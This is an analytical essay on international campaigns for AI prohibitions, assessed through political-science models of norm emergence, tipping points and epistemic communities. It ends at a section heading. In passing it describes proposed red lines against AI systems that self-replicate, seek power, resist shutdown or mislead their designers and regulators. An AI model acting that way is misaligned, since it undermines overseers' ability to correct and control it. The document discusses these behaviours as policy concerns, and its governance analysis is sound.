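# Advocacy Networks, Norm Life Cycles and the Campaigns for AI Red Lines

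## The campaigns for AI prohibitions and what they demand

Since the early 2010s, activists, scientists and former officials have campaigned for international rules banning certain kinds and uses of artificial intelligence. The oldest campaign concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Newer ones concern general-purpose AI. Some ask governments to agree on a short list of prohibited AI behaviors and uses, while others want to prohibit anyone from building AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Political scientists have studied earlier campaigns, including those against slavery, apartheid and landmines, and built models of how a moral claim held by a few people becomes a rule that states accept. Testing those models on AI requires knowing what each campaign wants and from whom.

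In this literature, a norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind, here mostly states. Because the standard must be shared, a conviction that only campaigners hold is a proposed norm. A treaty that its parties ignore is still law, but the norm supporting it is weak.

A red line is a use, behaviour or development of AI that states should forbid outright. Most AI regulation instead lets developers go ahead if they test, report or install safeguards. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, separates red lines on uses, which bind the people who deploy or operate a system, from red lines on behaviours, which bind the people who design it. For impersonation, a rule on uses would forbid people from directing an AI system to mimic somebody, while a rule on behaviours would require the developer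 to build a system that never passes itself off as human, whatever a user types. Rules on behaviours are much harder to satisfy, and the essay concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove compliance. Such rules are also hard to write. "Self-replication" names an act that a tester can look for, but "power-seeking" might cover a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power.

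Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though the campaigns against it do not all define it the same way.

A transnational advocacy network consists of activists, scientists, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and sympathetic officials in several countries who share values and exchange information to change policy. Shared conviction holds it together, whereas the members of an industry lobby have a commercial stake in the outcome. A network differs from a social movement mainly in size, since it can work with a few hundred people who have credible information and access to ministries, while a movement needs many people who will march, strike or boycott. These distinctions are not always clear in practice. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic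 have signed calls for AI red lines, and some of the networks described below now collect mass petitions.

### The campaigns

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of NGOs that formed in 2012 and launched publicly in London in April 2013. It first demanded a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. It now asks states for a treaty that would prohibit some systems, including those that target people, and require meaningful human control over the rest. For most of its history, it has pressed its case at the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. Other groups have since joined the effort. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum urged states to open treaty negotiations at the CCW's review conference that November, according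 to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, co-sponsored the forum with six governments and the Red Cross.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* reported that 24 experts signed a joint statement at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. Under the first four, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially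 help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Under the fifth, no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four. The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive". They mainly addressed governments, asking them to register large models and training runs immediately and to make access to global markets depend on meeting common standards. Developers would carry the burden of proof. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side, adds that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm".

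The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, when the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly. Three research and policy organisations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, later listed more than 300 individual signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, and more than 90 organisations. The signatories urge governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, and to have the red lines in operation and robustly enforced by then.

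A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a much larger demand, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its first backers ranged from Hinton to Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement has no addressee or date and does not specify who would judge whether the two conditions hold. Because of those conditions, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a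 Prohibition*, 2026). The institute has published two signature counts, 71,390 on the statement's own site and 134,015 in its list of open letters, which are probably earlier and later readings of the same running total.

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation with staff in Britain and the United States, makes the same demand directly to legislators, whom it has briefed since November 2024. It wants governments to coordinate so that nobody builds superintelligence anywhere. On its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, it claims the support of more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers and defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The Future of Life Institute instead defines it by performance on cognitive tasks, but the threshold varies from "essentially all" tasks in the statement's preamble to "most" in Hardin's release. A prohibition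 that begins at "most" tasks would take effect earlier, perhaps much earlier, than one that begins when an AI system is more powerful than a nation.

The newest text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was published in March with endorsements from trade unions, evangelical leaders and AI safety groups, most of them American. Its 33 clauses fall under five headings and range from child protection to criminal penalties for executives. One clause repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. Others require off-switches and rule out systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. The petition group Ekō is now gathering public signatures under the slogan *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*. According to *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), it hopes to take a million names to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives.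 The short pledge beside the signature box is far milder than the declaration. Signers support AI that "serves humanity" and call for accountability and investment, but the pledge does not mention superintelligence, so a million signatures would be weak evidence that a million people favour a ban.

Several of these campaigns share supporters. Bengio signed the IDAIS statement, the Global Call, the Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human declaration. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence and endorses ControlAI. CeSIA, which started the Global Call, also endorsed the Pro-Human declaration. One would expect such overlap in a network, and adding up the campaigns' signatory totals would count some supporters more than once.

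### Four demands

The campaigns have overlapping memberships but different demands, and a government can accept one demand while rejecting another.

Governments have also called for frontier AI to remain under human control, which is not the main demand of any campaign above. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. More leaders signed within days. Testing and oversight are ways to manage AI development rather than prohibit it. A company that passed its tests could go on building more capable models, and leaders did not endorse any red line by signing.

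| Demand | What states would do | Main backers | Addressee | Outright prohibition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Ban some weapon systems by treaty and require human control over the rest | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | States, chiefly in the CCW talks | Yes, for some systems |
| Human control of frontier AI | Require tests and oversight while development continues | National leaders, the European Commission | Governments and AI companies | No |
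| Specific red lines | Forbid named uses and behaviours, such as self-replication without human approval | IDAIS scientists, Global Call | Governments | Yes, for each item on an agreed list |
| Ban on superintelligence | Forbid anyone to develop it, in most versions until two conditions hold | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pro-Human declaration | Lawmakers; the Statement names nobody | Yes |

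The rows overlap in several places. The Global Call lists lethal autonomous weapons among its examples of possible red lines, although the weapons campaign is more than a decade older and has its own diplomatic forum. A red line on self-improvement comes close to a ban on superintelligence, because many researchers expect superintelligence to come from self-improving systems. When a reader of the organisers' launch post, also titled *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked why superintelligence was missing from the examples, one of the organisers replied that the line on self-improvement was meant to cover its precursors.

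In the same discussion, an organiser said the Call's text avoids the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign it. The organisers wanted the broadest possible coalition and settled on the loss of "meaningful human control", which advisers had told them was more concrete for policymakers. They were probably right that this wording would attract more signatures, but it also makes signing the Call weak evidence of what a signatory thinks about a ban on superintelligence.

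### A deadline without a list

Breadth also made the Global Call's demands less specific. It asks governments to agree on red lines, but its organisers have never said which ones. They state on their website that "the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. At the launch they offered eight examples, four on uses and four on behaviours, including AI in nuclear command, mass surveillance, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that nobody can switch off. By mid-2026 they had added two more, children's safety and large-scale superhuman persuasion.

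The organisers also report that six workshops in five countries "independently" identified the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and mass manipulation. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the campaign convened the workshops itself. Agreeing on areas of risk is also not the same as agreeing on red lines, since participants could all worry about mass manipulation and still disagree about when persuasion becomes a violation.

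The Call's deadline for having red lines in force, with enforcement, is 31 December 2026. The organisers' own plan, published alongside it, would only have brought states to the start of treaty talks by then, even if every step had worked. Under the plan, states might endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance might define a verifiable set in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

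The steps mostly did not work. The organisers' later account of their progress mentions only one thing from the Indian summit, a workshop they held there. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines there as one of four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. But the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary were global divides, capacity, human rights and children, and cooperation, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, again pressed for red lines and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).

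Later that month, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would take no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Global Call's website counts his vice president among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is a reason to read a campaign's list of its own successes with some care.

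Two days after Trump's speech, two of the Call's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, joined AI Safety Connect in issuing the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. The three groups recalled the deadline, then three months away, welcomed the leaders' call for human control, and urged governments to limit self-improvement and "open negotiations on international thresholds" immediately.

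Two more texts, both from November, belong with the demand for human control. On 9 November, France, five other countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration in Paris, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It sets no shared risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026); CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. On 23 November, at the close of a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His deadline falls almost eleven months after the Global Call's, and a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything.

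As of 5 December 2026, governments have no international agreement on AI red lines. A General Assembly resolution before the new year could still achieve the lesser aim of inviting negotiations. But the Call literally asked for working prohibitions with enforcement behind them by 31 December, and that will not happen, because neither a resolution nor anything else in sight could supply them in time.

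How much that matters depends on the model. Campaigners set deadlines to create urgency, but a norm can gain ground among states even while a deadline slips. The criteria in the models are how many states have adopted a norm, which states they are, and whether governments that endorse it then behave any differently. The two questions for each of the four demands are therefore which stage it has reached by December 2026 and what the models predict will happen to it next.

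## The norm life cycle and how a norm emerges

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life cycle of a successful norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. They drew this model from other scholars' case studies and illustrated it mostly with women's rights and the laws of war. They argued that different people, motives and kinds of influence matter at each stage.

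Norm entrepreneurs do most of the work during emergence. These are people or groups who name a problem and try to persuade others to adopt a new standard. Many gain nothing material from success, so Finnemore and Sikkink explain their efforts by empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. NGOs can rarely force a powerful government to act, so they try to change what officials regard as acceptable through persuasion. Facts help but may not be enough. The governments that entrepreneurs persuade early become norm leaders. Emergence ends at a tipping point, when enough states have adopted the norm, including some whose support is especially important.

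In a cascade, norm leaders, international organisations and activist networks press the remaining governments to follow. They do this mainly through socialization, praising governments that adopt the norm and censuring those that refuse, and sometimes adding material rewards or sanctions. Governments give way because they want legitimacy and a place among the states they regard as peers, and because their leaders care what others think of them. Legitimacy abroad also helps a government at home, since citizens judge it partly by what foreigners say about it. Many governments therefore adopt the norm during a cascade without a movement at home demanding it, which rarely happens before the tipping point.

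At the internalization stage, people follow the norm out of habit. Soldiers, lawyers and civil servants learn it in training and apply it without asking whether they should. Few people now argue whether women should vote or whether medics deserve protection in war. Such norms are powerful but easy to overlook because people rarely discuss them. Most proposed norms never reach this stage, and many never reach a tipping point.

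Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from compliance with it, and look for evidence of a norm in the excuses governments make. In the 1990s the United States insisted on keeping landmines in South Korea but repeatedly explained why it had to, which it would not have done if nobody had objected to mines. Something similar has happened with autonomous weapons. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer reported in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020) that most governments were paying lip service to human control over weapons. The equivalent for superintelligence would be a government that felt obliged to explain why it lets companies pursue the technology.

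### Women's suffrage

Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is votes for women. They date the start of the norm's emergence to the Seneca Falls convention in New York State in 1848. Campaigners had no international suffrage association until 1904. By 1930, twenty countries, about a third of those at the time, had given women the vote. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The pace rose from about one country every four years to more than two a year.

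The reasons for adoption changed as well. Finnemore and Sikkink rely on a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who found that before 1930 no country had adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. After 1930, countries that faced no such pressure adopted it too. This change is better evidence for a cascade than the raw count of adopters, which rose partly because new countries were writing their first constitutions.

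New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and great powers such as Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. AI campaigners might take heart from this, although New Zealand's women could vote whatever Britain did. A New Zealand ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would achieve very little while companies in California and Beijing went on building it. Autonomous weapons fall between these cases, since a state can keep humans in charge of its own weapons but gets no protection from anyone else's.

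The figure of eighty-two years for emergence also depends on the starting date. Counting from the founding of the international association gives twenty-six years. Finnemore and Sikkink suspected that norms were spreading faster by the late twentieth century, and pointed to the norm against violence against women, which went from emergence to cascade in under twenty years. The Global Call for AI Red Lines set a deadline about fifteen months after its launch. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty in fourteen months, according to Rosert and Sauer, but by then the campaign had already built broad support for a ban.

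### Entrepreneurs, platforms and frames

Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He wanted armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral, but under the existing norm, commanders treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink use the case to show that a new norm must always displace or accommodate an older one. Because the older norm defines proper behaviour, norm entrepreneurs sometimes misbehave on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

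The AI campaigns face several established norms. Defenders of autonomous weapons appeal to the laws of war, arguing that more precise machines will spare civilians. A ban on superintelligence conflicts with the freedom to do research, the presumption that companies may build what no law forbids, and national sovereignty. It also raises fears of concentrated power. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that when the Future of Life Institute released its statement, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that enforcing it would take a global body with practically unchecked authority. Because this objection is moral, campaigners cannot answer it with more evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. They have to describe an enforcement system that people would fear less than the technology.

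Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, as the weapons campaigners did. Others work through an existing one, whose agenda then shapes the norm. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. The organisers of the Global Call built their own coalition but chose to campaign at the UN, where many members care more about access to AI than about limits on it.

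In most cases, governments must also write an emerging norm into international rules before it can cascade. Written rules define what counts as a violation and let norm leaders coordinate their response. Women's suffrage was an exception, since it spread before most of the world had such rules. An AI prohibition probably could not spread without them, because outsiders would struggle to see what a company is training, whereas they can easily see whether women vote.

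Framing means choosing words and comparisons to present an issue as a particular kind of problem. Activists against the cutting of girls' genitals made little progress while they called it "female circumcision", because the term likened it to male circumcision, which many societies value. They did much better once they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

Rosert and Sauer applied the same idea to weapons, comparing autonomous weapons with landmines and blinding lasers. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before they came into regular use in war. These lasers had once seemed futuristic too, and their defenders argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing one. Advocates of a ban replied that the injury was permanent and cruel, and although the weapon was new, everyone could imagine going blind.

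Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. An autonomous drone inflicts the same wounds as a piloted one and may look identical. Engineers can add varying degrees of autonomy to almost any weapon, so campaigners cannot point to a clear category of objects to ban. The phrase "killer robots" drew press coverage, but it also gave the issue what Rosert and Sauer call a "sci-fi-feel", and opponents could dismiss the talks as premature. Campaigners had also borrowed the landmine campaign's argument that the weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but better technology might one day make that untrue. Rosert and Sauer advised them to argue instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and to demand a positive duty to maintain human control.

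The campaign has since moved in that direction. Stop Killer Robots now uses the slogan "Less Autonomy, More humanity" and lists "digital dehumanisation" among its main issues. The charge that autonomous weapons are science fiction has also weakened. In November 2026 a programme director at Amnesty International said they were "no longer a hypothetical future threat" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*, 2026).

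Campaigners against superintelligence face a worse form of this problem, because nobody has built the thing they want to forbid. Some have responded by tying it to losses that people already feel. The Pro-Human AI Declaration refers to a "race to replace" people as workers, caregivers and companions. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition fronted by online video makers, mentions scams, deepfakes and artists competing with copies of themselves. These frames reach more people, but they do not lead naturally to a ban on superintelligence, because such a ban would not affect today's deepfakes. Team Human's signers ask instead for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

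### Which norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink collected several hypotheses about which norms succeed. Norms should do better if they are clear and specific, and if they claim to be good for all people everywhere. A more precise hypothesis, from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, is that two kinds of norm spread well across cultures: those that protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially when a short causal chain links the act to the injury, and those that call for equal legal opportunity. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which many of the same people ran, never reached a tipping point. Drinkers seemed to harm mostly themselves. Norms against drinking and smoking gained strength later, when people learned about foetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke.

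In *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics* (2003), Richard Price reviewed case studies and concluded that campaigners do better when they can graft a new norm onto an accepted one. For example, a norm against extrajudicial killings emerged quickly because states had already accepted the underlying human rights standards.

The scores below apply four of these hypotheses to the AI demands. They are rough judgements, since none of these scholars offers a scale.

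| Demand | Clear and specific | Universal claim | Short chain to bodily harm | Fit with accepted norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Human control of frontier AI | Low | High | Low | High |
| Specific red lines | High for some items, low for others | High | High for help with weapons of mass destruction, lower for most others | High for weapons of mass destruction, low for self-improvement |
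| Ban on superintelligence | Low | High | Low | Low |

All four demands make universal claims, so the hypothesis about universality does not distinguish between them. Bodily harm distinguishes them much better. An autonomous weapon selects and kills a person, so the causal chain is very short, although campaigners have had few identifiable victims to show. The harm from superintelligence could be far larger, but it depends on several disputed steps: someone builds the system, it acquires aims that its makers did not intend, and people fail to stop it. Human control of frontier AI is a safeguard against many harms rather than one harm with a particular victim.

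A red line on autonomous weapons fits accepted norms only in part. The laws of war already limit how armies may kill, but Rosert and Sauer point out that no treaty requires meaningful human control. A red line on human control of frontier AI fits more easily, because governments already require safety tests for aircraft and medicines. It is also the vaguest of the four, because almost any company can say that humans control its models, and a requirement to test them does not define what would count as losing control.

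Some proposed red lines can build on existing norms more easily than others. A ban on AI help with biological weapons can build on existing treaties. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes this kind of grafting, asking that red lines "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments". National law offers less to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only one prohibition on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons across its twenty jurisdictions, and none on offensive cyber capability. The largest group of binding prohibitions in the sample fell outside the six areas the Call's workshops agreed on. Other groups want to graft red lines onto international human rights law, and participants at a 2026 meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*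 debated how to do so. Human rights law would suit a rule against mass surveillance better than one against AI self-replication.

The call to ban superintelligence is simple, but what the ban would cover is unclear, and supporters and critics argued about this as soon as the statement appeared. Ball complained that nobody could say how existing research would continue under a ban that lasted until scientists agreed the technology was safe. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander also defended stating a shared aim first and working out the details later.

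Tegmark is right about emergence, when campaigners are still trying to establish that something is wrong. His analogy with child labor gets weaker once governments have to write rules. An inspector who finds a ten-year-old in a mill can enforce the law, wherever it sets the age limit, but finding a superintelligence would be too late. A workable ban would therefore have to forbid something earlier and easier to measure, such as very large training runs, and the one-sentence statement doesn't specify what.

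Ball said he would have kept silent if the statement had left out its two conditions and simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised, because he assumed the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. A flat prohibition would have been clearer but would probably have lost some signatories who want superintelligence eventually.

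By these criteria, the campaign on autonomous weapons should be well ahead, and in diplomacy it is. But it still has no treaty after thirteen years, so the hypotheses may be better at predicting which norms attract support than which ones powerful states accept. Price doubted that a norm's content explains much. He argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that states still permit, and that the ban on them is due in good part to an older prohibition on poison.

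### AI scientists as an epistemic community

A campaign on a technical subject can also gain influence through experts. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of *International Organization* defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their country's interests are, so they turn to these experts to interpret it. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their views become routine policy. Haas adds that experts shape the form of a policy, but the distribution of power among states still strongly affects how far governments follow them.

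AI scientists meet Haas's definition only in part. Most presumably share the value of protecting human welfare, but they do not share beliefs about causes or standards of evidence. Bengio and Hinton think advanced AI could escape human control, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has long dismissed such warnings. In their 2024 statement, the IDAIS scientists said developers could show that a system respects the red lines through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These standards differ widely, and a model that passed rigorous testing might be unable to meet the standard of mathematical proof.

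Scientists come closest to agreement when they say the least about policy. In 2023 hundreds of them signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, and they continued to build more capable models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which did make a policy demand, was still signed by five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Their support carries authority, but it does not show what the rest of the field believes. The statement's first condition is a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, and scientists have not agreed on how they would recognise one.

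Many of the experts also work for the companies they want to restrain. The Global Call's signatories include current or former staff of Baidu and xAI, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Jie Tang, who founded the Chinese developer Z.ai, is on the campaign's list of *Individual Signatories*. Haas's definition does not exclude people with commercial interests, and a warning deserves extra weight when the person giving it could lose money by it. Access to evidence is a harder problem, because much of what anyone knows about the newest models comes from inside a few companies, and a government cannot easily tell whether an employee is silent because of doubt or because of a contract. The list of signatories also includes the heads of ControlAI and PauseAI US, who are professional campaigners and so belong to an advocacy network, whether or not the scientists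 who signed form an epistemic community.

Experts can influence policy even when they disagree among themselves. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were split into several factions but united by common ground against their rivals. AI scientists who favour testing and human oversight resemble that group fairly well. They also now have an official channel, since the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its first report in time for the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Under Haas's theory, the demand for human control of frontier AI therefore has the best prospects. A ban on superintelligence has much weaker prospects because experts disagree about the danger itself. Mai'a Cross's *Re-thinking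 Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) criticised researchers for looking almost entirely at scientists. Diplomats and arms inspectors have expertise too, and on autonomous weapons theirs may count for more than that of AI researchers.

### Gatekeepers

Activists first need other activists to take them seriously. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies why some causes get campaigns and others do not, describes how this happened with autonomous weapons in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. Academics had been warning about these weapons since 2004, but the large humanitarian groups ignored them for years. The ICRC's president raised the ethical issues in a speech in late 2011, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. The campaign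 had 29 members by mid-May 2013, and Rosert and Sauer counted 160 by 2020.

The academics' arguments had changed much less than their sponsors had. Carpenter calls organisations with this power gatekeepers, and in humanitarian disarmament the main ones are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. The gatekeepers neglected depleted uranium ammunition, which armies have used and critics say has harmed thousands of people, and states never negotiated a ban on it. These cases do not prove that gatekeepers cause success, because gatekeepers may pick the issues that look winnable. The rush of 2012 and 2013 may also owe something to campaigners who knew one another from the landmine and cluster-bomb campaigns.

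Nearly every gatekeeper that matters has now taken up the issue of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty were among the groups that urged states to negotiate a treaty in November 2026, as Common Dreams reported, and the ICRC and UN Secretary-General Guterres have also taken up the issue. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Guterres and UN human rights chief Türk support specific red lines, and that Türk also warned the Human Rights Council of existential risk.

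The ban on superintelligence has different backers. The endorsers shown on the Pro-Human declaration's website include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and Common Cause, but not Human Rights Watch, Amnesty or the ICRC. American unions and watchdog groups can influence votes in Congress but have little standing in Geneva. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to linking the two campaigns, since it has backed the weapons campaign for years, organised open letters in support of it and helped to produce *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched film about killer drones.

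Human rights organisations are paying attention to general-purpose AI but disagree on what to ask for. In September 2026, more than sixty civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, which would stop work well short of superintelligence, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A month later, eighty organisations and individuals endorsed MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, an open letter that treats AI chiefly as a human rights matter. Human Rights Watch could take up superintelligence if it came to see it as a human rights issue. The ICRC has less room to do so because its mandate is armed conflict, which doesn't cover a ban on civilian research.

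## Tipping points and which states count

A norm leaves the emergence stage once enough states have adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink were cautious about saying how many are enough. Statistical studies had persuaded them that tipping points exist, but nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. They offered two tentative hypotheses, one about how many states must adopt a norm and the other about which states.

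### One-third of states, including the right ones

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm seldom tips until at least a third of all states have adopted it. The United Nations now has 193 members, so a third means at least 65 states. A norm with that many supporters could still stall. Finnemore and Sikkink give figures for women's suffrage, which had twenty adopters in 1930, and for the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which had sixty supporters in May 1997. Both norms went on to spread, so these cases cannot show how often a norm reaches one-third and gets no further. Autonomous weapons may be an example of this, since well over a third of states have voted for UN resolutions on them without agreeing on a treaty.

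Under the second hypothesis, a state is critical if the norm's substantive goal is compromised without it. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain both produced mines, and Finnemore and Sikkink think their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty may well have contributed to the cascade later that year. Both countries had also been essential to the spread of the first Geneva Convention 130 years earlier. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing. Under Nelson Mandela, South Africa's support for the landmine ban influenced governments across Africa and beyond.

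A cascade does not need every critical state. The United States at first supported a landmine ban and then refused to sign the treaty, but the norm spread anyway. The United States looks like a critical state by the definition above, because it wanted to keep its mines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink do not say how many critical states a norm can do without. This omission makes the hypothesis hard to test, because an analyst could always decide afterwards that the missing states had not mattered much. The definition is more useful if one first specifies the goal and then asks whether a particular state could defeat it alone.

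### Counting supporters of the landmine ban

Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that after the norm tipped, "124 states ratified" the landmine treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. At the ceremony, 122 states *signed* the treaty, and eight more signed in the following twelve months, according to the appendix to political scientist Margarita Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019). A government that signs a treaty declares that it intends to join, but it is usually bound only once it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. The landmine treaty needed forty ratifications to enter into force and did not get the fortieth until September 1998.

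The error also affects Finnemore and Sikkink's suggestion that, where a norm has a treaty, the treaty's entry into force may be a useful proxy for critical mass. This proxy fails for landmines because the fortieth ratification came nine months after the rush of signatures, which would place the tipping point after the cascade.

Petrova puts the tipping point much earlier than they do. Four states supported a landmine ban in August 1994 and 21 in October 1995. By 22 April 1996 the number had reached 29, about 15% of all states. It had become clear by then that the CCW talks in Geneva would not produce a full ban, and Canada let it be known that it would hold a separate meeting on what to do next. Support for a treaty on cluster munitions grew faster still. Eight states favoured one in September 2006. During ten days at a CCW review conference that November, the number rose to thirty, and Norway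 then announced its own negotiations. Petrova's counts for the two campaigns are similar at each step:

| Step | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| A state breaks away to start separate talks | 29 (April 1996) | 30 (November 2006) |
| First conference of the new process | 50 (October 1996) | 46 (February 2007) |
| Declaration before the final negotiations | 97 (June 1997) | 82 (February 2008) |
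| Signing ceremony | 122 (December 1997) | 94 (December 2008) |
| New signatures in the next twelve months | 8 | 10 |

Petrova also reports that 65 states, just over one-third of the UN's members, had endorsed the cluster munitions declaration by May 2007. The campaign had gained about six states a month in the six months before that, but it gained fewer than two a month over the next nineteen. If adoption sped up once one-third of states had joined, the later rate should have been higher. Some of the slowdown may come from comparing declaration endorsements with treaty signatures, because signing a treaty commits a government to more.

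The landmine figures have the same weakness. Finnemore and Sikkink count 60 supporters in May 1997, and Petrova counts 97 endorsements of a declaration in June. Thirty-seven governments are unlikely to have changed their minds within weeks, so the two figures probably measure different kinds of support. Choosing one over the other would produce a different curve with a different tipping point. For the AI campaigns, any target from 29 to 65 states is therefore defensible, but reaching it would not guarantee success.

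### Why small differences can stop a cascade

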